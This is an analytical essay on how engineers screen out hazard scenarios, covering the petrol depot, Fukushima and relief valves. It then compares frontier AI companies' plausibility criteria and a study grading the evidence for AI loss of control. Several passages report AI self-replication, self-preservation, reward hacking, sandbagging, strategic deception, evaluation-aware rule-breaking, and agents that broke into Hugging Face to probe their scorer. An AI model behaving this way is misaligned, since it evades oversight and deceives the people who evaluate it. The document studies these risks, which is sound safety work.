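The strongest reason to judge a scenario not credible is that it is physically impossible. A pump that can deliver at most 8 bar cannot burst a vessel built for 20 bar. That claim fails if someone finds another source of pressure, such as trapped liquid that expands when heated, or if a later owner fits a higher-pressure pump. Impossibility is much harder to establish for natural hazards, because the physical maximum may be unknown. Analysts then tend to use the largest flood or earthquake on record, which makes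 the judgment about frequency rather than physical possibility.

A claim that a scenario is infrequent fails if better data raise the estimate, if the scenario's steps turn out to depend on one another, or if conditions change. An estimate for explosions on a railway is out of date once the railway doubles its traffic. Even a correct estimate may not justify excluding a scenario if there are many others like it.

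When a team wrongly claims that a scenario would have minor consequences, it has usually stopped tracing the effects too soon. To refute the claim, a reviewer would look for further damage the first event could cause, or for people who have moved in nearby since the claim was made.

Analysts can save work by letting a worse scenario cover a milder one, provided the milder one is milder in every respect that matters to the safeguards. For example, if a wall can hold the contents of the largest tank, nobody needs to study spills from the smaller ones separately. At Buncefield, the planners' worst case was a collapsed tank, which involved more petrol than an overflow but did not cover the vapour cloud that the overflow produced.

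Convention is the weakest ground because it depends on an agreement about what designers need to consider. A reviewer can show that the case does not meet the convention's conditions, for instance because the two failures are related, or object that the convention suits a different technology. Pressure-relief engineers have decades of experience with their equipment, which gives some support to their practice of ignoring unrelated failures that happen at the same time. A developer of a new kind of system would need some comparable experience to justify the same practice.

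### What a written justification should contain

A later reader should be able to check the exclusion and notice when it no longer holds. The airliner crash from the previous section, with invented details, can serve as an example.

| Item | Entry for the petrol depot |
|---|---|
| Exact scenario | An airliner on a scheduled flight accidentally crashes onto the depot and ruptures at least one tank. Light aircraft and deliberate crashes have separate entries. |
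| Ground | Low frequency: about once in ten million years, against a limit of once in a million. |
| Evidence | The accident rate per flight, the number of flights on nearby routes, and the area in which a crash would rupture a tank. |
| Assumptions | The routes do not move, traffic stays below 50,000 flights a year, and the depot does not expand. |
| Conditions for reopening | A new runway or route, traffic above the stated figure, new tanks, or evidence of a higher accident rate. |

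A vaguely worded scenario tends to exclude too much. If the record said only "aircraft crash", a later reader might suppose that the team had also considered a hijacking. Keeping the figure beside the label also helps, because without it readers cannot distinguish a scenario just below the limit, which another reviewer might well have kept, from one thousands of times rarer.

Conditions for reopening are easy to neglect because the people who change a plant are often not the people who assessed it. In 2013 an explosion at a Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killed two workers. It began when pressure ruptured a reboiler, a heat exchanger that boils liquid for a distillation column. According to CHEManager's *CSB Cites Poor Safety for Williams Explosion*, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the company had installed block valves that cut the reboiler off from its relief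 device, and had not properly reviewed the change.

A note reading "reopen if anyone adds a valve between this vessel and its relief device" would at least have given the installers a prompt. It is doubtful that they would have acted on it, since the CSB also found that the company had not effectively completed a key hazard analysis. In 2016, the CSB recommended that the API revise its standard. According to the CSB (2024), the current edition highlights the need to define relief requirements for every mode of operation, including "standby" and "out of service".

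### Adding up the exclusions

Suppose a team sets aside 400 scenarios, each at just under 10⁻⁶ per year. Each decision complies with a limit of one in a million, but the combined frequency approaches

400 × 0.000001 = 0.0004 per year,

or once in 2,500 years. Over forty years of operation, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1.6%.

This is close to the worst case, because most excluded scenarios will be well below the limit, and some may overlap. If they averaged a tenth of the limit, the total would be once in 25,000 years. But a team that kept only the yes-or-no labels cannot tell which total is closer to the truth.

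Lists this long are not unusual. Hawkins's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes an analysis of an automated system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The analysts applied seven guidewords, such as "loss of function" and "incorrect direction", to 24 component functions and found 113 hazardous malfunctions. A second method produced more than 1,000 causal factors.

The NRC instructs its reviewers to consider the combined frequency of hazards that may each be acceptable alone. In a hypothetical case in their standard, a nearby factory and accidents on the railway, the road and the water could each produce a damaging shock wave about once in ten million years. The reviewer may judge the four sources together frequent enough to put a shock wave in the design basis.

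Aircraft regulators accounted for the accumulation of risk across failure conditions when they set their probability limit. Their guidance starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about 10% caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. This gives a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally among them, allowing 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. They admit that the figure of 100 was arbitrary. An aircraft with 400 such conditions, all at the limit, would exceed the budget fourfold, but the total can at least be compared with a stated budget.

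ISO 26262 instead instructs teams to ignore the number of vehicles on the road when they rate exposure. That makes sense if the aim is to give every driver the same protection. But a team might then call a situation incredible because each driver meets it only once in 10,000 years, even though it would occur about 100 times a year in a fleet of a million cars.

The size of the list also depends on how finely the team divides its scenarios. The petrol tank in the earlier example overflows once in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ per year, well above a limit of 10⁻⁶. A team could split this overflow by month, day of the week and three daily shifts, which makes 12 × 7 × 3 = 252 scenarios. Each would have a frequency of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year, below the limit, so the team would screen out all of them even though the tank is exactly as dangerous as before.

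Splitting a hazard into narrower scenarios can accidentally make each one seem too unlikely to count. A careful analyst distinguishes overflows by the part that failed, the weather and the grade of petrol, partly because a full description makes a scenario easier to check. ISO 26262 guards against this problem by requiring that the level of detail in the list of driving situations not inappropriately lower the integrity level. The NRC applies its limit to each "type of accident", which helps only if the types are broad enough.

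Types can also be too broad. "Any release of petrol" would be credible at every depot and would not help engineers decide what to build. A reasonable middle course is to add up the frequencies of all the scenarios that one safeguard would prevent, such as every overflow that a working cut-off switch would stop, and compare the sum with the limit. The team can also keep a running total of everything it has excluded and set a separate limit for that total. The convention on double jeopardy needs this check as much as any frequency rule does. A plant with 40 independent upsets has 780 possible pairs. If each pair overlapped once in 55,000 years, some pair would overlap about once in 70 years, although most pairs would probably not overwhelm a relief valve.

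### Failures with a shared cause

The calculation for double jeopardy assumed that the two upsets were independent. Now suppose that one in fifty of the first kind comes from a power cut that also brings on the second. The two then occur together at a rate of at least

0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per year,

or once in 500 years, about a hundred times as often as before. Nothing in the description of either upset need have changed. An engineer who looked at them separately would see two different failures in two different pieces of equipment, and might never ask whether they drew power from the same supply.

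An unnoticed earlier failure has a similar effect, even when the causes are unrelated. PTQ (2022), a refining trade magazine, discusses a bypass valve that operators may open only once or twice every few years, so nobody will know if it has stuck. The article concludes that a failed bypass valve during an unrelated upset is not double jeopardy. Fluid Handling Pro likewise treats such latent failures as a single event that the engineer must consider.

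The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the valve sticks once in 20 years on average and someone operates it every two years. A stuck valve then goes unnoticed for about a year on average, so the valve is stuck about 5% of the time. If an upset happens once in ten years, it will coincide with a stuck valve about once in 200 years. The coincidence is much more likely than in the earlier calculation because the fault lasts a year instead of eight hours.

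Instruments can create the same problem. Some plants use an automatic shutdown system instead of a relief valve, or alongside one. A committee draft from the API (2024) describes such a system as sensors, logic and final control elements that bring the process to a safe state. If the shutdown system shares a sensor with the ordinary controls, one false reading can both cause the overpressure and prevent the shutdown. PTQ describes a related case in which a single transmitter fails, so the operator who should respond never receives the alarm.

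When it is unclear whether a pair of failures is credible, engineers can use a calculation instead of the convention. *Quantification of Double Contingencies in Overpressure Design Philosophy By Fault Tree Analysis* (2016) proposes using fault trees to decide when a double jeopardy scenario becomes credible. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. A shared power supply appears in the tree as one item feeding two branches, provided the analyst knows about it.

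Analysts have often not known whether failures were independent. The NRC's *NUREG-1150*, a study of severe accident risks at five American reactors, reports that years of analysis and operation had revealed dependencies between systems and common-mode failures (several parts failing in the same way) that specialists recognised less well at the time of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. It advises readers to view estimates of reactor core damage below 10⁻⁵ per year "with caution" because of the remaining uncertainties. The screening limits for single events are at least a hundred times lower. A single event can be rarer than core damage from all causes, but a team that claims 10⁻⁷ for a combination of failures should have an unusually good reason to believe they are independent.

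An emergency shut-off system stands idle nearly all the time, so it can be broken for months before anyone needs it. A team that only counted failures might have overlooked this and set aside the Buncefield overflow as a coincidence of a stuck gauge and a failed shut-off system.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

Water was the shared cause at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained its first licence there in 1966 with a design tsunami height of 3.1 metres, based on the wave that reached a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. The first four reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO raised the design height to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and to 6.1 metres in 2009.

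In 2002, the government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that a great tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, which runs parallel to the coast, although the historical record contained none directly offshore. It put the probability over thirty years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. A 6% chance in thirty years is roughly one earthquake every 500 years, thousands of times more frequent than the limits the NRC applies to off-site hazards. Some seismologists disputed the assessment.

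In 2008 TEPCO's engineers took a model of the earthquake that had devastated the coast further north in 1896, moved it to the trench off Fukushima, and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers discussed the result that summer. They regarded the assumed earthquake source as unproven, asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and did not adopt the figure for the design. TEPCO reported the figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011.

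Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's external power supply and sent a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres over the site. Seawater flooded the buildings and disabled most of the emergency generators, switchgear and batteries, and the cores of three reactors melted. The plant had several generators in case one failed, but many of them, or the switchgear they depended on, were in basements that a single flood could reach.

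TEPCO's managers had asked for more research on the 15.7-metre wave without formally declaring it not credible. The request was defensible in itself, since the science was contested. But for almost three years it had the same practical effect as judging the wave not credible, because the plant had no extra protection.

The independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the disaster was "manmade" and that TEPCO and the regulators could have foreseen and prevented it. In its Director General's 2015 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency attributed much of the failure to a widespread assumption in Japan that the country's plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. It also criticised TEPCO for taking no interim measures after the higher estimates, and the regulator for not requiring prompt action.

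Japanese courts have been more cautious about how much a different decision would have helped. In 2022 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the state was liable for damages. The majority thought that a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out, because the real earthquake was far larger than the one in the calculation and the water came over the site from a different direction. In 2025 the same court upheld the acquittal of former TEPCO executives on criminal charges.

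These rulings concern liability, but a scenario can deserve study long before anyone could be guilty of ignoring it. TEPCO also had options other than a sea wall. It could have installed watertight doors and put a few generators on higher ground without knowing the height or direction of the wave, and it could have started this work while the civil engineers were still considering the wave's source.

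## Plausibility labels for AI risks

Engineers who screen hazards near a reactor can compare an accident rate with a limit. Frontier AI companies have no such rates for the harms that worry them most, and their written plausibility criteria contain no frequencies. The leading companies ask only whether someone can describe a path to the harm, a yes-or-no question. A group of researchers has since proposed grading the evidence instead.

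### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous capabilities the company measures and which safeguards it must have before it releases a model. OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
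- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those attackers, using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

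The word "plausible" also appears in the third criterion, which overlaps with the first because any capability with a plausible threat model for severe harm must have a causal pathway to that harm. The third criterion mainly adds a definition of "severe".

Three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each, High and Critical, and tests its frontier models against them. It must not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards even during development.

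"Research Categories" are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. The five categories are acting autonomously over long periods, "sandbagging" (performing worse in tests than in real use), replicating and adapting without help, undermining safeguards, and assisting with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them, and to publish summaries where it can.

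A risk can be plausible and still go untracked, as with nuclear weapons. The pathway is easy to describe. A model helps a group design a bomb, and the group obtains fissile material, builds the bomb and detonates it. Nobody doubts the severity. OpenAI gives two main reasons for leaving this risk in the Research Categories. One is a problem of measurability, since much of the necessary knowledge is secret and nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The other is that an attacker would face large physical obstacles, such as getting the fissile material. That reason concerns likelihood, which is not among the five criteria.

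OpenAI places autonomous replication in the Research Categories because it considers the threat models too immature for tracking. It left persuasion out of both lists, saying that persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI did not argue that either risk lacks a causal pathway.

OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as its foundation in May 2026. That August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise it. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that a forthcoming model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The changes described in August concern monitoring, alignment and security, and leave the five criteria unchanged.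 OpenAI has also introduced safety cases (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

### Meta's criteria and the industry's wording

OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria. Meta (2025) had four criteria and kept them with small changes in its second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies, described four similar features in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

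| Criterion | OpenAI | Meta | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to the harm | An identifiable causal pathway | An identifiable causal pathway, with at least one threat scenario that testers can simulate | A "credible pathway", which may be unlikely |
| Measurement | A separate criterion | Covered by the need for a simulation | Not among the features |
| Size of harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Large-scale and devastating | Many people severely harmed, or tens of billions of dollars |
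| Novelty | Not achievable with the tools of about 2021 | Not achievable without general-purpose AI | More than existing tools already offer |
| Speed | Immediate or irremediable | Immediate or irremediable | Immediate or potentially irreversible |

Meta calls a risk "plausible" only if it can be simulated, while OpenAI can call a risk that nobody can simulate plausible but not measurable. OpenAI's wording seems clearer, because a reader can tell whether a risk is implausible or just can't be measured with the available tests.

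Meta's first version of the novelty criterion had a flaw because it compared a risk with what "existing tools and resources" already allowed. Once several companies had released models that could help with an attack, those models would be existing tools, and the risk would no longer count as new. Meta fixed this by adding "without access to general-purpose AI", and OpenAI addressed the same problem by suggesting 2021 as the baseline.

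The second version also added loss of control as a risk area. Meta found that many routes to disaster involve the failure of the same few controls. It therefore tracks two such failures instead of trying to list the harms that might follow: losing the ability to evaluate an AI system before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta says in a footnote that it assumes catastrophic harm would eventually result if a system stopped performing as intended.

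Without this assumption, Meta's own criterion would require someone to trace the last link in the causal pathway. A reasonable argument for the assumption is that grouping scenarios by the safeguard that would prevent them avoids splitting one danger into many improbable scenarios. But a reviewer who doubts that catastrophe would follow has no scenario in the framework to examine. Meta has also held back some other loss-of-control threats until further research makes them measurable, though it says they may be just as important.

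The Frontier Model Forum says a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, because the possible catastrophe justifies considering improbable scenarios. Engineers, by contrast, may call an event "not credible" because it is rare. The Forum sets no minimum probability. It admits that developers have limited evidence about how harm would come about and warns them against "becoming overly speculative", but doesn't explain how to tell when they have become so.

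### Foreseeable risks and mandatory categories

Laws have begun to limit this choice for companies. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident.

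A developer that never looked for a pathway could say that it had identified none, but it would find it harder to claim that the danger was not "foreseeable". The new definition also requires far less harm than the older one in the *Preparedness Framework*. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the new definition but fall short of the "thousands" in the older one.

The EU Code names four systemic risks that companies must assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies do not have to decide whether each category is plausible, but they still judge the scenarios within it. OpenAI's newer framework therefore covers manipulation, although its older one left out persuasion. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

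OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. These are similar to the conditions for reopening in the petrol depot's record, but OpenAI's commitment covers the model's remaining risk, not the scenarios the company screened out.

### What the pathway criterion lets through

Almost any coherent story can meet OpenAI's first criterion, the pathway criterion. Suppose a popular AI assistant tells drivers that a grinding noise from their brakes is harmless. Millions of people ask it about their cars, some of them postpone repairs, and several thousand die in crashes over ten years. This story meets the criterion because each step could follow from the last and the assistant is part of the cause.

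The story also meets the severity and measurability criteria, since thousands die and testers could easily ask the assistant about brakes. Novelty is debatable, because car owners could find bad advice online in 2021, but not from a single source that so many people consulted. The story fails the last criterion, because the deaths build up slowly and the developer could correct the advice once someone noticed the pattern. OpenAI would therefore not track this risk, even though it is plausible by its definition.

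Meta's simulation requirement would not exclude the story either. It does filter out vague fears, because someone has to write the scenario in enough detail to act it out. But a simulation shows whether a model can play its part in a scenario, and provides little evidence of how often people would ignore their brakes.

OpenAI chooses which risks to measure mostly by their severity, novelty and speed, and by whether a test is available. None of its five criteria concerns likelihood, which the company considers later, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for a particular release.

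There are good reasons for such a permissive first filter. Later criteria can remove a risk that it wrongly admitted, but they cannot restore one that it wrongly dropped. Describing a pathway takes an afternoon, while building a reliable test of biological capability may take months, so it makes sense to be permissive at the stage that takes less work. A permissive filter also keeps new dangers that a test of evidence tends to exclude.

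The defence depends on the later criteria removing the right risks, and measurability is the one that may not. A risk can fail this criterion because scientists do not yet know how to test for it, which does not show that it is safe to ignore. The Research Categories reduce this problem by keeping such risks under study. Engineers who set a scenario aside as "not credible" usually have no similar category for it, and might benefit from one.

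A permissive filter also misses risks that nobody has proposed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The scores cover written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse.

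### Grading the evidence for loss of control

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use a grade instead of a yes-or-no judgement of plausibility. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. They study cases where the system seeks power and resists correction, and exclude the gradual handover of decisions to machines.

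They considered Glette-Iversen and colleagues' view that plausibility combines likelihood with the strength of the supporting knowledge. They decided that likelihoods would be too hard to justify in this field, so they kept only the strength of knowledge. Their labels therefore describe how good the evidence is and whether it supports or contradicts the scenario.

From published threat models they took eight properties that would make an AI system harder to control:

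- agency, the ability to plan and pursue goals without supervision;
- autonomous replication, the ability to make and maintain copies of itself;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model pursues an unintended goal that happened to produce good results in training;
- persuasion;
- reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the way a model's work earns reward;
- self-preservation, or resistance to being shut down;
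- situational awareness, the ability to know what it is and what situation it is in, and to act on that knowledge;
- strategic deception, which means creating false beliefs in pursuit of some other end.

They then selected 19 studies, some of which covered several properties, giving 25 pairs of a study and a property. Three of the researchers independently scored each pair on construct, content and external validity. Construct validity is whether the experiment measures the property. An experiment on deception would score poorly on this if the model might have been following an instruction to lie. Content validity is whether the experiment covers all the important parts of the property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

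A majority decided whether each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A fixed rule then combined the three scores into a label for the study.

| Scores | Study finds the property | Study finds against it |
|---|---|---|
| Any "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |
| No "insufficient", at least two "caution" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| No "insufficient", at least two "reasonable" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |

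A second rule combines the studies of each property. The property is "highly plausible" if at least one study has that label and none points the other way, even weakly. It is "weakly plausible" if that is the strongest label any study has and most of the studies agree on the direction. The same conditions apply in reverse to "implausible". The property is "speculative" if all the studies are speculative, or if about as many studies point one way as the other.

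### Autonomous replication worked through

Two of the 19 studies deal with autonomous replication. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that AI systems could copy themselves without human help. All three raters scored the study's construct validity as "reasonable". Two gave "caution" for content validity and one gave "insufficient", partly because the experiment did not cover the whole replication process. All three gave "caution" for external validity. With one "reasonable" and two "cautions" across the three types of validity, the study counts as weakly plausible evidence of autonomous replication.

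Black and colleagues (2025) tested the separate tasks a model would need to perform to replicate, and found that current models fell short. The study received the same majority scores as Pan and colleagues' study but had the opposite result, so it counts as weakly implausible. Because one study supports plausibility and the other opposes it, the property is labelled "speculative".

A single vote could have changed the result. One rater judged the content validity of both studies "insufficient". If another rater had agreed only about Pan and colleagues, that study would have become speculative and the property "weakly implausible", whereas agreement only about Black and colleagues would have made the property "weakly plausible".

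The two studies may not conflict. Copying files to another machine under favourable conditions is much easier than obtaining money and computing power, avoiding detection and continuing to spread. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that neither study showed a model doing all of this. A fair summary might be that in mid-2025 models could perform part of the process but had not demonstrated the whole. This is more useful than the label "speculative", which, under the rules, also applies to a property when every study of it is badly flawed.

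It is nonetheless hard to see how anyone could safely produce much better evidence. The most realistic experiment would be to release a model onto the internet and see whether it spreads. Uuk and colleagues accept that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never achieve high external validity. A low grade can therefore reflect limits on what people are willing to test.

### Results under stricter and more generous scoring

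Six of the eight properties were labelled weakly plausible. Uuk and colleagues also estimated how the labels would have changed if the raters had been stricter or more generous.

| Property | Studies for / against | Stricter | Actual | More generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
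| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
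| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Strategic deception is the only property that stays at least weakly plausible under all three scorings. But most of the experiments on it prompted or strongly guided the model towards deception, so they are weaker evidence of whether a model would deceive people on its own.

Stricter scoring lowers most of the labels to "speculative", but it makes the label for situational awareness firmer. More generous scoring switches that label from against the property to in favour of it. The best study of this property, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), found that models failed tasks that required knowledge of their own situation. It is the only one of the 19 studies to earn a "highly" label, and it counts against the property. Two other studies count as weakly plausible evidence in favour, which keeps the property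 as a whole from being labelled "highly implausible". If strict raters downgrade those two to "speculative", the overall label becomes "highly implausible".

For that to happen, the strict raters must also leave Phuong and colleagues' scores unchanged. Two of the three raters supported each of the study's two "reasonable" scores, and losing either score would have reduced the study to weakly implausible. The actual label is also open to question. Besides Phuong and colleagues' study, two studies are weakly plausible and two are weakly implausible, and a literal reading of the rules could make the label "speculative".

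The raters also had to decide whether each study was evidence for or against, and the published agreement figures do not cover that decision. Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024), for example, is subtitled "Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection". Uuk and colleagues count it as evidence against situational awareness because the ability did not generalise robustly, but another reviewer might well have called it weak evidence in favour.

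On the validity scores, all three raters agreed in 60% of cases, and two of the three agreed in nearly all the rest. This looks better than it is, because 78.7% of all the individual scores were "caution". From the published scores, two raters picked at random agree about 72.9% of the time, while raters who scored at random, but gave each score as often as the real raters did, would agree about 64.2% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

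(0.729 − 0.642) ÷ (1 − 0.642) ≈ 0.24,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Uuk and colleagues describe this as fair, and report a higher figure of 0.67 on a measure designed for lopsided scores. The raters also used AI models to look for weaknesses in the studies. The models assigned no scores, but some of the agreement may come from raters having read the same machine-written criticisms.

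### Evidence after mid-2025

The 19 studies tested models available up to mid-2025. Later evidence suggests that the label "weakly implausible" is out of date for at least one part of situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested.

Uuk and colleagues had discounted some earlier findings of this kind because a model might recognise public test questions from its training. In September 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. Greater awareness of being evaluated reduced their covert rule-breaking, and less awareness increased it. Memorised questions would not easily explain this change in behaviour.

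The Hugging Face break-in also provides some evidence of situational awareness. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests that the agents knew they were being scored and acted on that knowledge. Neither finding shows that a model understands its own inner workings, which Uuk and colleagues also include in their definition of situational awareness.

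### Weak evidence and low probability

Uuk and colleagues do not claim to have validated their rules. Validating them would require an independent measure of how plausible loss of control is, and none exists. Their sensitivity analysis changes how strictly the raters score but keeps the same rules for combining the scores, so it does not show how much the results depend on those rules.

Under the rules, additional studies of similar quality cannot raise a label. Goal misgeneralisation is "weakly plausible" based on one study, which the raters suspected might have measured random or inconsistent behaviour. Strategic deception has the same label after six favourable studies, four of them good enough to count as weakly plausible. Six experiments with the same flaw may be little more convincing than one, but experiments with different flaws should make a reader more confident, and the rules provide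 no way to show this.

Uuk and colleagues preferred studies that had influenced debates about AI safety, which creates a further difficulty because striking positive results attract more attention than null results. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since even a selection tilted towards positive results supported only "weakly plausible". This is a fair reply to the charge that they exaggerated the danger. It does less to resolve doubts about the balance of studies for and against a property, which partly determines the label.

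Their headline label for loss of control as a whole is "weakly plausible". They say this label summarises the evidence on the separate properties and does not estimate their combined effect. But they also describe the properties as necessary contributors to loss of control. If all eight were necessary, the case for loss of control could be no stronger than the case for the least plausible property, and they rated situational awareness weakly implausible. The label makes more sense if some properties are helpful but not necessary. For instance, a system already running on thousands of its developer's computers might do great damage without copying itself elsewhere.

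Uuk and colleagues treat weak evidence for a risk as a reason to look for better evidence, through independent assessments and incident reports. They reject reading "weakly plausible" as "unlikely", though a reader could also easily make that mistake. Two experts could accept all of Uuk and colleagues' scores, yet one might put the chance of losing control of an AI system within ten years at 1% and the other at 40%. Glette-Iversen and colleagues would want each expert to give a probability range alongside the grade. A regulator with money to study only one of two "weakly plausible" risks would also need those ranges, even if they were rough.

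## Rating threats from intelligent adversaries

The engineers used the accident rate per flight and the number of flights nearby to exclude an accidental airliner crash at the petrol depot. They left deliberate crashes to a separate entry, which they could not fill in from the same data because those figures do not help predict whether someone will choose to fly an aircraft into the depot.

Past frequency is a poor guide to attacks partly because attackers look for weak points. Suppose a depot has ten gates, one with a broken lock. A runaway lorry that hits a gate at random will hit the broken one a tenth of the time, but a thief who checks the gates first will use it nearly every time. An attacker can also make failures coincide. Two unrelated upsets might overlap by chance once in 55,000 years, but that figure doesn't apply if one person causes both.

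Attackers also react to defences. They may wait, choose a less protected target, add resources or change method. The US standards agency NIST calls this "threat shifting" in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), written for federal information systems. Once the depot mends the lock, its record of break-ins through that gate describes an attack that nobody is likely to try again. A record with no attacks is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that nobody wants to attack the site, that the defences have deterred attackers, or that someone is still preparing.

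### Capability, intent and opportunity

When analysts have no usable frequency for an attack, they consider the capability, intent and opportunity an attacker would need. Capability covers skills, tools and money. Intent is the wish to cause this particular harm, and opportunity is access to the target at a time when the attack could work. For example, a resentful employee with access to a control system may want to sabotage it but lack the skill, while a foreign intelligence service may have the skill but no motive.

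A deliberate attack needs intent, capability and opportunity, so a team can set a threat scenario aside if one is missing. The written justification should state which one, because each can change for different reasons. A political crisis can create intent within days. Capability usually takes longer to build, although a new tool may shorten the work. Opportunity changes when a company connects a machine to the internet or hires a contractor.

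Sources differ in how they divide up capability, intent and opportunity. NIST rates capability, intent and "targeting", meaning how persistently the adversary pursues a particular organisation. It counts the ability to create opportunities as part of capability. "Attack feasibility", a rating of how easily an adversary could carry out an attack, covers capability and opportunity but leaves out intent.

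### Attack potential in road vehicles

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, requires carmakers to rate the feasibility of each attack path on four levels from "very low" to "high". They combine this rating with the severity of the harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5. The scale can confuse newcomers, because "high" feasibility means the attack takes little effort, as *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains.

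The standard lets the carmaker choose the rating method and gives three examples in an annex. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, comes from an older standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Assessors score each attack on five kinds of difficulty and add up the points. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces the example values.

| Factor | Points |
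|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find the weakness and to develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
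| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses the same bands.

Take an unspecified attack that an expert could complete within a month, using restricted information, easy access and specialised equipment. The total is

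4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 18,

so the feasibility is medium. Now suppose that a capable AI assistant lets someone who is merely proficient finish the same work within a week. The total becomes

1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 12,

and the feasibility is high, although nobody has altered the car. Either change alone would have left the total at 15, still medium. An assessor who asked only whether AI saves time, or only whether it replaces expertise, would therefore have kept the old rating.

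The points for time jump from 4 to 17 once an attack takes longer than a month. If the expert in the example needed six weeks, the total would be 31 and the feasibility very low. A tool that saved two weeks would lower the total to 18, skipping the "low" rating. Cutting the work from a month to a day is a much larger proportional saving but removes only four points.

Adding the points also treats the difficulties as interchangeable. An attack that needs strictly confidential information but is otherwise trivial scores 11, which counts as highly feasible. A single obstacle can stop an attacker who cannot get round it, but no factor is worth more than 19 points, so one obstacle alone can never bring the rating below medium.

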